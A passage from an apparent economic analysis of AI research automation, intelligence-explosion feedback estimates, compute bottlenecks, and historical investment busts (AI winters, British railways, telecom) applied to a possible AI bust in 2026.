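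With an r of 1.3, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about three years, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

They still think AI could cause an intelligence explosion, meaning an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Historical estimates put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though for two of them the uncertainty range includes values below 1. Using the average, they calculate that once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

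For the tenfold acceleration to happen, r would have to stay high while efficiency improved about 360-fold. The calculation also uses an average λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Researchers would therefore make one another more productive instead of getting in one another's way. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the acceleration would take about 32 months and require efficiency to improve more than 100,000-fold.

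Training time could also slow progress. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this would allow.

The potential AI research workforce is large. By one estimate, OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about half a million tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Running that many would leave OpenAI no compute for its customers. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, although the cost of running the best available model has recently at least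 tripled each year.

### How strong is the feedback now?

AI does only part of AI research today, so Cunningham and colleagues work out a condition that doesn't require full automation. They follow an improvement around the loop and multiply three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The three are:

- how much efficiency rises with research effort, which is r
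- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises.

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement more than pays for the next.

They set r to 1, because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. For the third elasticity they use their estimate that capability rises 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. With an r of 1, the next 2.7-fold gain takes 2.7 times as much research effort, and the 6.5 points have to supply it. Each point must therefore add about 15% to research effort. (This percentage and those below are continuously compounded.)

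The second elasticity is the hardest to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues make only a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which is too small for the feedback to sustain itself. Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold to reach that threshold.

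The true figure is probably lower than 9%. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for experiments. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points.

However, the 15% threshold depends on r as much as the 9% estimate depends on the survey. If r were 2, each point would need to add only about 8%, so Anthropic's 9% would be enough. If r were 0.8, the threshold would be 19%. Both values of r are compatible with the historical data, so this test is weaker evidence against self-sustaining feedback than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

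Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the second elasticity from spending. Earlier research implies that a model one point higher on the index is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the effect of that improvement depends on the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be at least half if the improvement is worth 30% more copies, and essentially the whole budget if it is worth 15% more. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

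The share is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting figure, outsiders can't tell how large the share is now. The increase suggests that AI has become much more useful in research, but also that research effort may be growing faster than the threefold a year in the calculation. If so, r is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%, unless efficiency gains have sped up to match.

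Even feedback too weak to sustain itself would make a slowdown milder. The product of the three elasticities is currently about 0.56, if the fourfold productivity gain is right. In the example with frozen staff and chips, this feedback would make each doubling of efficiency take about 1.36 times as long as the last, instead of twice as long. AI would still recover only a small part of what the company lost by freezing its budget. Efficiency would rise about 16-fold in five years, compared with 6.5-fold without AI's help and 243-fold if inputs had kept growing.

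### Do more researchers need more chips?

These calculations combine all research inputs into a single quantity, but AI systems that do research need compute for experiments just as human researchers do. If a company gets ten times as many researchers and no more chips, each has a tenth as much compute for testing ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily additional researchers can substitute for compute.

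The elasticity of substitution measures how readily compute and researchers can replace each other. If it is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute per researcher. Above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits research no matter how much AI labour is added. The feedback from AI doing AI research could then sustain itself only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. In that case a constant number of human researchers would also be enough, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

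They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, training compute and the price of renting chips. Then they analysed the data in two ways.

| What counts as the compute input | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 2.58 | Researchers can easily replace compute |
| The number of experiments near the size of the leading models | −0.10 | Researchers cannot replace compute |

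A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

The estimates conflict because leading models grew so quickly. If a company's research compute grows 100-fold, but the leading model also takes 100 times as much compute to train, the company can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Relative to wages, the price of compute fell sharply over the period, but the price of a full-size experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If research depends on raw compute, they were switching to an input that was getting cheaper, so compute was a substitute for researchers. If it depends on full-size experiments, they were spending more on an input that was getting more expensive, presumably because researchers couldn't replace it.

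The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used nine times as much of OpenAI's compute that year as final training did. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. The second result depends especially on this assumption, because a fixed ratio implies a constant number of full-size experiments.

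The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. With a different calculation, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but that is hard to accept for this one.

Much depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Scaling laws already let them predict a large model's error from much smaller ones, which favours the optimistic estimate. But Gundlach and colleagues found that many methods help mainly at large scale, so small experiments might miss the best ideas. Learning to work with models a thousandth of the size would multiply the number of useful experiments by a thousand, but this would be a one-time gain. To remove the bottleneck permanently, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

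Companies could learn more without an expensive trial by asking research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, AI labour probably can't replace growing compute.

### The slower kind of progress sets the pace

Tadepalli models only whether AI labour can replace human labour, leaving out compute for experiments. He objects to measuring research as a single quantity because that implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

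The feedback from AI improving AI research can sustain itself only if the returns to efficiency and capability both exceed 1, because the kind of improvement with the lower return eventually determines the rate of progress. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. For example, if every task is essential and people must still do a tenth of the work, AI can speed up research at most tenfold, however little compute it needs. And if AI learns to do nearly everything but never needs less compute to run, a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed number of AI systems doing research, which must be spread over more tasks while ideas keep getting harder to find.

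Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing the logarithm of annual efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of annual staff growth at leading AI companies (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He measures capability with METR's time horizons. Tasks become rarer as they get longer, and he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the progress that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45, which would leave a comfortable margin. But he derived the 60% from 96 tasks METR uses to test AI, and real research may involve many more long tasks.

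He then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and on very noisy data. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

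Because the return on efficiency is so close to 1, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. If research inputs grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume after including compute for experiments, the return would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. Tadepalli averages four efficiency estimates, one of which counts only gains that don't depend on a model's size. That estimate is about 9% a year, and using it alone would reduce the return to roughly 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic for companies that already train very large models, but it suggests that much past progress depended on growing compute.

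The model could also be too pessimistic. It would count an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue only as a gain in efficiency on that task, though such an AI might be worth far more. In discussing how research gets harder, Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that more capable AI might form better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments. This would ease the shortage of compute as well as of researchers.

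### What AI companies have measured

Most evidence about AI's present contribution comes from the companies themselves. The table gives figures collected by Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | low single digits (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | – | about 8 times the 2024 level (second quarter of 2026) |
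| Choices between research decisions in which AI beat human researchers | 50% (models from 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (early 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The amount of code written is the weakest of these measures, because AI can write more code than a person would need for the same job. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code but thought they were only about four times as productive, and even that estimate was probably too high.

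The 26% figure covers much more than coding. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. But the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks AI has yet to automate.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't imply a large acceleration. If every task is essential and AI gives no help with the other 74%, research can speed up by at most 1.35-fold (1 ÷ 0.74). If tasks can substitute for each other as easily as Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 2.2-fold. AI does help with some of the remaining work, so the true limit is higher. In the first case, raising the automated share from 26% to 50% would increase the limit only from 1.35-fold to twofold, while going from 90% to 95% would increase it from 10-fold to 20-fold.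 Most of the acceleration would therefore come when nearly all tasks are automated, which may be too late for a company that is running out of money.

The remaining tasks may also be the hardest. AI generally beats people at optimisation problems with time limits of 8 to 40 hours when a program can quickly score each attempt. It does much worse at working out why a complicated research project has failed. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A model that runs thousands of experiments but can't tell why they failed would still need a person to decide what to try next.

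AI has made some discoveries about how to train AI. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut language models' training time by 1%. When efficiency triples every year, that equals about three days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve dates from 2025, and newer systems are more capable, but a company would need a steady supply of such discoveries, or much larger ones, to replace the growth of its other inputs.

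If AI had greatly accelerated research, models should be improving much faster. Epoch AI's index has risen about 19 points a year since late 2025, compared with a longer-term trend of 14. AI may have contributed somewhat to the faster rise, but the pace has not doubled, and companies may just have used more compute. A large acceleration inside the companies could take months to appear in released models, so a very recent one might not show up in the index yet.

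Companies have reasons to exaggerate how much AI contributes to their research, since investors value companies that seem close to automating it. They also have reasons to understate AI's contribution, because governments might restrict a technology that was improving itself. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring standard reports on automation. The most useful figures would show how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of research advances AI produced.

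Forecasts differ almost as much as the estimates. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts could all be right, because such a system might work too slowly, or need too much compute, to triple the pace of progress.

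### Faster research may not bring more revenue

Growing revenue can strengthen the feedback, because a company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips to improve its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that the effects of revenue and automated research add up, so progress could accelerate even if neither was strong enough alone. A bust would weaken both, because AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to do experiments. Automated research is therefore a poor substitute for investment that has already collapsed, though it could help prevent the collapse if it improved products soon enough.

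But progress in AI research may not carry over to the work customers pay for. Reinforcement learning mostly improves skills with checkable answers, which include some parts of AI research. Efficiency could therefore rise rapidly while AI improved much more slowly at jobs with no clear right answer. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

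If AI speeds up only part of AI research, the acceleration could soon end. Suppose half of a training run's compute goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. If AI cuts the compute needed for the first process to almost nothing, the whole run needs about half as much compute, and further progress on that process saves very little. A company might see a year of rapid gains, raise money on the assumption that they would continue, and then find that AI had already made most of the improvements it could make.

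## How did earlier AI and investment booms end?

AI researchers have raised money on promises of rapid progress before, and twice much of that funding disappeared. Historians usually date these two "AI winters" from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 into the 1990s. Investors also lost a great deal of money on British railways in the 1840s and telecom companies around 2000, even though the technology worked and customers paid for it.

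### The 1970s: methods that failed on larger problems

Many early AI programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. A program that has ten options at each step and checks a million sequences a second can check every six-step sequence in one second, but would need more than eleven days to check every twelve-step sequence.

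| Steps in the solution | Possible sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 9 | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would add only three steps. Because of this problem, called the combinatorial explosion, returns to compute were much worse than they are under today's scaling laws. Even with the low exponent of 0.155 from the Chinchilla law, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the tasks AI can complete almost three times as long, however long they already were.

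Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he named the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of AI's disappointments. He found that programs succeeded only when their programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject, such as how chemical structures affect mass spectrometer readings. He saw respectable results in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but was much more critical of work on robots and general problem-solving.

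John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that Lighthill said he had no previous knowledge of the subject, and replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. This second point was a weak defence, because they still had no general way around it.

The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and research continued at only a few universities. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million government computing initiative.

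American funders had already become impatient. They stopped supporting machine translation after spending about $20 million, because a 1966 review found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In 1969, Congress required DARPA, the defence department's research agency, to concentrate on projects with a direct military use. DARPA wanted a system that could respond to a pilot's spoken commands, but Carnegie Mellon University's system recognised words only if they were spoken in a particular order. DARPA cancelled the $3-million-a-year contract in 1974.

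The cuts mainly hurt a few large laboratories. The historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s, citing membership of the main American AI research group, which grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest rather than money, but the increase suggests that the field kept growing while its biggest grants disappeared.

Work on some of the most useful ideas also continued. Companies later used statistical methods from the Carnegie Mellon speech project in their products, and speech recognition was a $4 billion market by 2001. Neural networks had attracted little funding since the late 1960s, but a few researchers kept working on them. Interest revived in the mid-1980s with backpropagation, a method developers still use to train networks with several layers.

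### The late 1980s: products that cost too much to maintain

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, XCON, chose the components for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved the company $40 million in six years. By 1985, companies worldwide were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. That equaled about 0.02% of American output, roughly a hundredth of the share that the four largest spenders have reached in 2026.

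Many companies ran expert systems on Lisp machines, computers designed for the programming language Lisp. General-purpose computers improved faster, and in 1987 ordinary workstations became a cheaper alternative. The Lisp machine industry, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year, and most of the manufacturers had failed by the early 1990s.

A more fundamental problem was that expert systems couldn't learn, so people had to update the rules by hand. The systems also made absurd mistakes in unusual cases. Even XCON eventually became too expensive to maintain. Expert systems did get harder to improve as they grew, but this difficulty was specific to systems built from handwritten rules.

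Governments were disappointed too. In 1981, Japan set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build machines that could hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. The project ended in 1992 without achieving these goals. The United States responded to the project with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. But in 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and made deep cuts to AI funding.

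Neural networks again improved with relatively little money. In the late 1980s, researchers developed convolutional networks, which are good at recognising images, and in 1997 they developed a network with a longer memory for sequences. AlexNet, which helped start the present boom, was a convolutional network trained with backpropagation. Its main ideas had lasted through the winter, but they needed far more data and compute to become so useful.

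### British railways in the 1840s

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has studied several investment manias in detail. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives figures for the British Railway Mania, when railway construction reached 7.3% of the country's output in a single year. The table combines his data on the railways and the British economy.

| Year | Railway investment | Share of British output | Miles in service | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
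|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
| 1856 | £9.0 million | 1.2% | 8,707 | £22.0 million | £2,527 |
| 1860 | £10.9 million | 1.4% | 10,433 | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

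Speculation in British railways peaked in the autumn of 1845, but construction took years, so investment didn't peak until 1847. Companies kept building while their shares fell, because a half-finished line earned nothing. By 1851, investment had fallen 77% from its peak.

Individuals had provided almost all the money for the railways, and most of them were new to the stock market. Charlotte Brontë's shares, which had once risen to £120, were worth £20 by the end of 1849. Charles Darwin's shares, in a larger company, had fallen by only about 55%. Railway shares then recovered somewhat, but in 1855 *The Economist* still described the railways as great commercial failures.

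These losses occurred even though railway revenue rose every year and doubled between 1845 and 1850. The capital invested almost tripled over the same period, so revenue fell from 6.9% of that capital to 5.2%, and the companies still had to pay their running costs from this revenue. Revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. Odlyzko argues that investors ignored public information from which they could have foreseen the shortage of demand.

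Railway investors in the 1840s had some reason for confidence. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes a railway mania in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but made money for its investors. It seemed to have collapsed until the finished lines turned out to be successful. Odlyzko thinks this experience helped mislead investors in the 1840s. AI investors could make the same mistake if they treat earlier failed predictions of a bust as evidence that any amount of spending will pay off.

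The railways themselves stayed in use, and the network more than quadrupled in length between 1845 and 1860. Enthusiasm for building them also returned. According to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022), the 1860s boom added about as much track as the one in the 1840s.

### Telecom and internet companies around 2000

New technology and changes in regulation set off a telecom boom in 1997 (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003, *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*). Demand forecasts became very uncertain and proved very inaccurate. One popular claim was that internet traffic doubled every three months, which would mean 16-fold growth a year.

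Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the amount of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold. Better equipment also let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data, so total capacity could grow about 500-fold. Demand grew only about fourfold. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. The technology was still improving, and it had improved so quickly that companies needed much less new fibre than they had laid.

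Shareholders lost heavily. An index of communications-equipment makers fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, according to the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. *Caution and Opportunity* (Wu, 2025) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 76%, with losses of over $5 trillion by 2002. The Nasdaq did not pass its 2000 record until 2015.

Lenders lost money too, because telecom companies had borrowed heavily. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the industry's debt at $650 billion. Global Crossing, which built an international fibre network, was worth about $50 billion in early 2000 and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. Its shares fell from $65 to 30 cents, according to Caslon Analytics.

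The fibre remained, and internet companies later benefited from cheap capacity. The economist William Janeway calls such episodes "productive bubbles". DeLong's *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots* quotes an essay in which Janeway observes that the companies that built the infrastructure went bust but left it in place for new companies to use.

### Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster

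A technology can also stop improving on its best-known measure without an investment bust. The DC-3, the leading airliner of the late 1930s, cruised at about 330 km/h. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at roughly 900 km/h. Airliners today fly at about the same speed as the 707. If speeds had kept growing at the rate they did between the DC-3 and the 707, airliners would now fly at about 20,000 km/h.

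Engineers knew how to build faster airliners. Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew at twice the speed of sound, but it carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. The United States had also banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of their sonic booms. Few passengers would pay enough to cover Concorde's costs, and airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor.

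Manufacturers made aircraft cheaper to run instead. New airliners burn roughly half as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as those of the late 1960s, and the number of passengers rose about 14-fold between 1970 and 2019. AI could follow a similar path if customers decided that existing models were good enough and wanted lower prices. But customers may have much more reason to pay for better AI models than for faster aircraft. A faster aircraft only shortens a journey that people can already make, while a more capable model may do work that earlier models couldn't do at all.

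### How does the AI boom compare?

SBI Funds Management, an Indian investment company, estimates that AI spending will average about 3.6% of American output between 2025 and 2032, compared with 2.2% for the American railroad boom and 1.1% for the dotcom boom, according to Mint. The AI figure is an eight-year average that includes six years of forecasts, so it is not directly comparable with the 7.3% for British railways, which covers only the peak year. British railway investment averaged about 3.8% of output over the eight years from 1844 to 1851. If the forecasts are right, AI spending would therefore be similar to the Railway Mania as a share of output, but most of that money has not been spent yet.

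Share prices don't settle the question either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that standard statistical tests can falsely detect a bubble when an important technology arrives. After they removed the part of share-price growth that productivity, patents and investment in information technology could explain, explosive growth remained in the dotcom boom, mainly from December 1999 to March 2000, but not in the AI rally from 2020 to 2025.

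This is only mildly reassuring, because a boom can itself raise investment in information technology, so the test may count excess data centres as evidence of real technical progress. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that the relevant question is whether future cash flows can justify the prices investors pay, because a technology can survive even if investors overpay.

The table compares the AI boom with the railway and telecom booms on four points that affect how it might end.

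| | British railways, 1840s | Telecom, around 2000 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | Revenue doubled in five years | Demand grew about fourfold in four years | OpenAI and Anthropic have annualized revenue of at least $115 billion together |
| Debt | Individuals provided almost all the capital | $650 billion | The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure |
| Life of the main assets | Decades | Decades | Perhaps three to six years for chips |
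| Concentration | Many companies and small investors | Many network companies | Four companies do most of the spending |

AI has far more paying customers today than it had before either AI winter. In the 1970s, a handful of officials could end most of the funding, but today's companies could keep selling their existing models even if investors stopped paying for new ones. Railways also had growing revenue, but their investors lost money because capital grew faster than revenue. Telecom is a less exact comparison because it had too much capacity, while AI companies are still short of compute. However, investors' money funds part of the demand for compute, so demand could fall quickly if AI companies had trouble raising more.

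EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railroads borrowed heavily until they were offering more bonds than investors wanted. Many went bankrupt and brought down a large bank, and the financial panic of 1873 followed. Mint cites the finance professor Aswath Damodaran's view that the dotcom crash mostly hurt shareholders because internet companies needed little physical infrastructure. That is true of many websites but not of the telecom companies that built the networks.

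It is hard to say whether AI is more indebted than telecom was, because the two totals measure different things. Telecom's $650 billion equaled about 6% of American output in 2001, compared with about 3% for the banks' exposure today. But the bank figure includes some loans that don't depend on AI revenue and leaves out bonds that other investors hold.

Railway track was still useful when revenue per mile recovered after about a decade, but a chip bought at the peak of the AI boom would probably be obsolete after that long. Unused fibre could also benefit from better equipment at each end of the line, while an old chip gets no faster. The Lisp machine is a closer precedent for chips, because its value fell when cheaper computers could do the same work. Railways are a better comparison for data-centre buildings and grid connections, which can serve several generations of chips.

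A data centre is also easier to leave unfinished than a railway. Half a railway line may connect nothing useful, but a company can open one hall of a data centre and delay buying chips for the next. AI companies that aren't bound by purchase contracts could therefore cut their spending sooner than railway companies did.

The four largest spenders have large profits from other businesses, so they can absorb losses that would have ruined a railway company. DeLong suggests that the big technology platforms are investing partly to defend their existing businesses, which could keep them spending even when AI earns a poor return. But Amazon accounts for about 30% of the four companies' planned spending, so a change in its strategy could noticeably reduce the total.

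The companies also depend on one another. Wu points out that firms such as Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and CoreWeave are often each other's customers, suppliers and investors at the same time. If OpenAI couldn't pay for the computing it has promised to buy, some of its suppliers would lose expected revenue and the value of their stakes in the company.

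## What would happen to AI after a bust?

A bust would quickly cut off money for new AI projects, but the existing data centres, models and customers would remain. By late November 2026, shares in AI companies had fallen a long way, but investment had not. Fakti.bg's *Wall Street Journal* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of that newspaper's analysis, put Nvidia 48% and Oracle 60% below their peaks. Weaker companies had already begun to experience some of the effects a bust would have, although this was not one.

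### The chips stay on, but the owners may change

Existing data centres would most likely keep running. Their owners have already bought the chips, so they lose less by leaving them on as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs. Suppose running costs take 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, as in the earlier example. If rents fall 35%, that dollar becomes 65 cents, and the owner keeps 25 cents after running costs instead of 60. The owner would still do better than by switching off, but would default if it owed its lenders 50 cents. Whoever then bought its chips cheaply could make a profit at the lower rent.

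The companies most at risk are neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out AI chips. Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* quotes a Gartner analyst who expects new owners to take over the assets of failed neoclouds, probably at lower prices. The data company Credit Benchmark puts a neocloud's chance of defaulting within a year at 4.8%, which compounds to about 18% over four years. Gartner thinks four in five could fail or be bought by the end of the decade. Both estimates could be right, since a company can be bought without defaulting, but Gartner expects a much harsher few years.

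Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that chips lose value faster than borrowers repay the loans secured on them. He thinks most of what lenders recover would come from selling sites with electricity and grid connections, at a discount, to large companies with good credit. This is a blogger's forecast, but banks already seem to prefer borrowers with strong customers. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, describes a planned $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave that depends on a contract with Meta. He also reports that Microsoft is using fewer neocloud suppliers and building more of its own capacity.

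### Would compute get cheaper?

Compute would probably get cheaper after a bust, though recent prices are hard to interpret. Waters cites a report that SpaceX cut the rent on Nvidia's newest chips by up to 35% in November, five weeks after Elon Musk described intense demand for them. The cut could be the start of a glut. However, the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reports that neoclouds lost Chinese customers to new American restrictions and tried to resell the capacity in the United States and Europe, which pushed rents down. Also in November, an adviser to businesses told Kulp that spare capacity was very difficult to find.

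Chip rental prices can also fall during a boom. Feeley cites a 57% drop in the short-term rental price of one popular Nvidia chip between late 2023 and October 2025, when investment was growing rapidly.

Cheaper compute would help AI companies survive, but only if they were free to look for a better price. If rents fell 35%, such a company could cut its computing budget by 35% and still rent as many chips as before. OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments could leave it paying boom prices after the boom ended, unless its suppliers agreed to renegotiate.

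### New orders fall before research does

Some projects are already in trouble. CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report, says analysts found at least 47 large American data-centre projects facing delays, cancellations or blocks in October. Bernstein analysts considered only about 35% of planned sites realistic. These figures partly reflect local opposition and slow grid connections, which would hold up projects even if money were plentiful. Nvidia's cut in its commitments to neoclouds, from $36 billion to $32 billion, is a more direct sign of financial caution.

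The largest companies are still increasing their investment. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). This was more than twice as much as a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. Estimates of how large the cuts might be still rely on analogies, such as the 77% fall in British railway investment between 1847 and 1851.

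Nobody has seen how today's AI labs behave when money runs out, so the effect on research is more speculative. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter argues that investment and new people entering the field drive both the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms. A bust would interrupt both kinds of progress at once, so the reader expects AI to slow down much more than internet technology did after the dotcom crash.

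A bust could slow progress on the most expensive models, because the cost of setting a new record has been rising every year. A company might try to save money by cancelling its next big training run, but final training accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a deep cut would have to reduce experiments too. Researchers with fewer chips could still develop new ideas, as they did during both AI winters, but they might have to wait years to find out which ones work at large scale.

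### Customers keep using existing models

People would probably go on adopting AI after a bust. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, and 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year. None planned a cut. The survey was done between May and July, before the sell-off, and a recession could change the executives' plans. But many companies have barely started using the models they already have. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) suggests that adoption comes in bursts, separated by long plateaus in which organisations work out how to adapt to the new tool.

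*Russell's Teapot*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, claims that subscription fees don't even cover the cost of running the models, and that customers would use AI less if they had to pay for every token. If this is right, prices would rise when investors stopped covering the losses. But cheaper chips would reduce the cost, and Anthropic's reported operating profit in the second quarter suggests that the claim is too broad. Light users and businesses may pay enough to support a service even if heavy users on cheap subscriptions don't.

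A recession could speed up or slow AI adoption. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) cites an argument that job losses in a downturn could speed up the replacement of workers with AI. It also notes that businesses might have less money for AI and keep relying on people.

### How much would progress slow?

Suppose a bust slows the growth of training compute from fivefold to 1.3-fold a year. Compute can still grow that fast after a large spending cut. In the earlier example, where companies spend 1, 2 and 4 units in successive years, halving spending to 2 units a year would still expand the stock of chips by 29% in the first year and 22% in the second.

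If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, effective compute grows 3.9-fold (1.3 × 3) instead of 15-fold (5 × 3). Epoch AI's index has risen by roughly equal steps for equal multiples of compute, so logarithms give the right comparison:

**ln(3.9) / ln(15) = 1.36 / 2.71 ≈ 0.5**

Progress would be about half as fast, or 7 index points a year instead of 14.

But algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because experiments need compute. The last row of the table assumes that experimental compute is the only research input, that it grows at the same rate as training compute, and that β is 1. It uses an r of 0.68, the value at which fivefold growth in compute produces today's threefold growth in efficiency.

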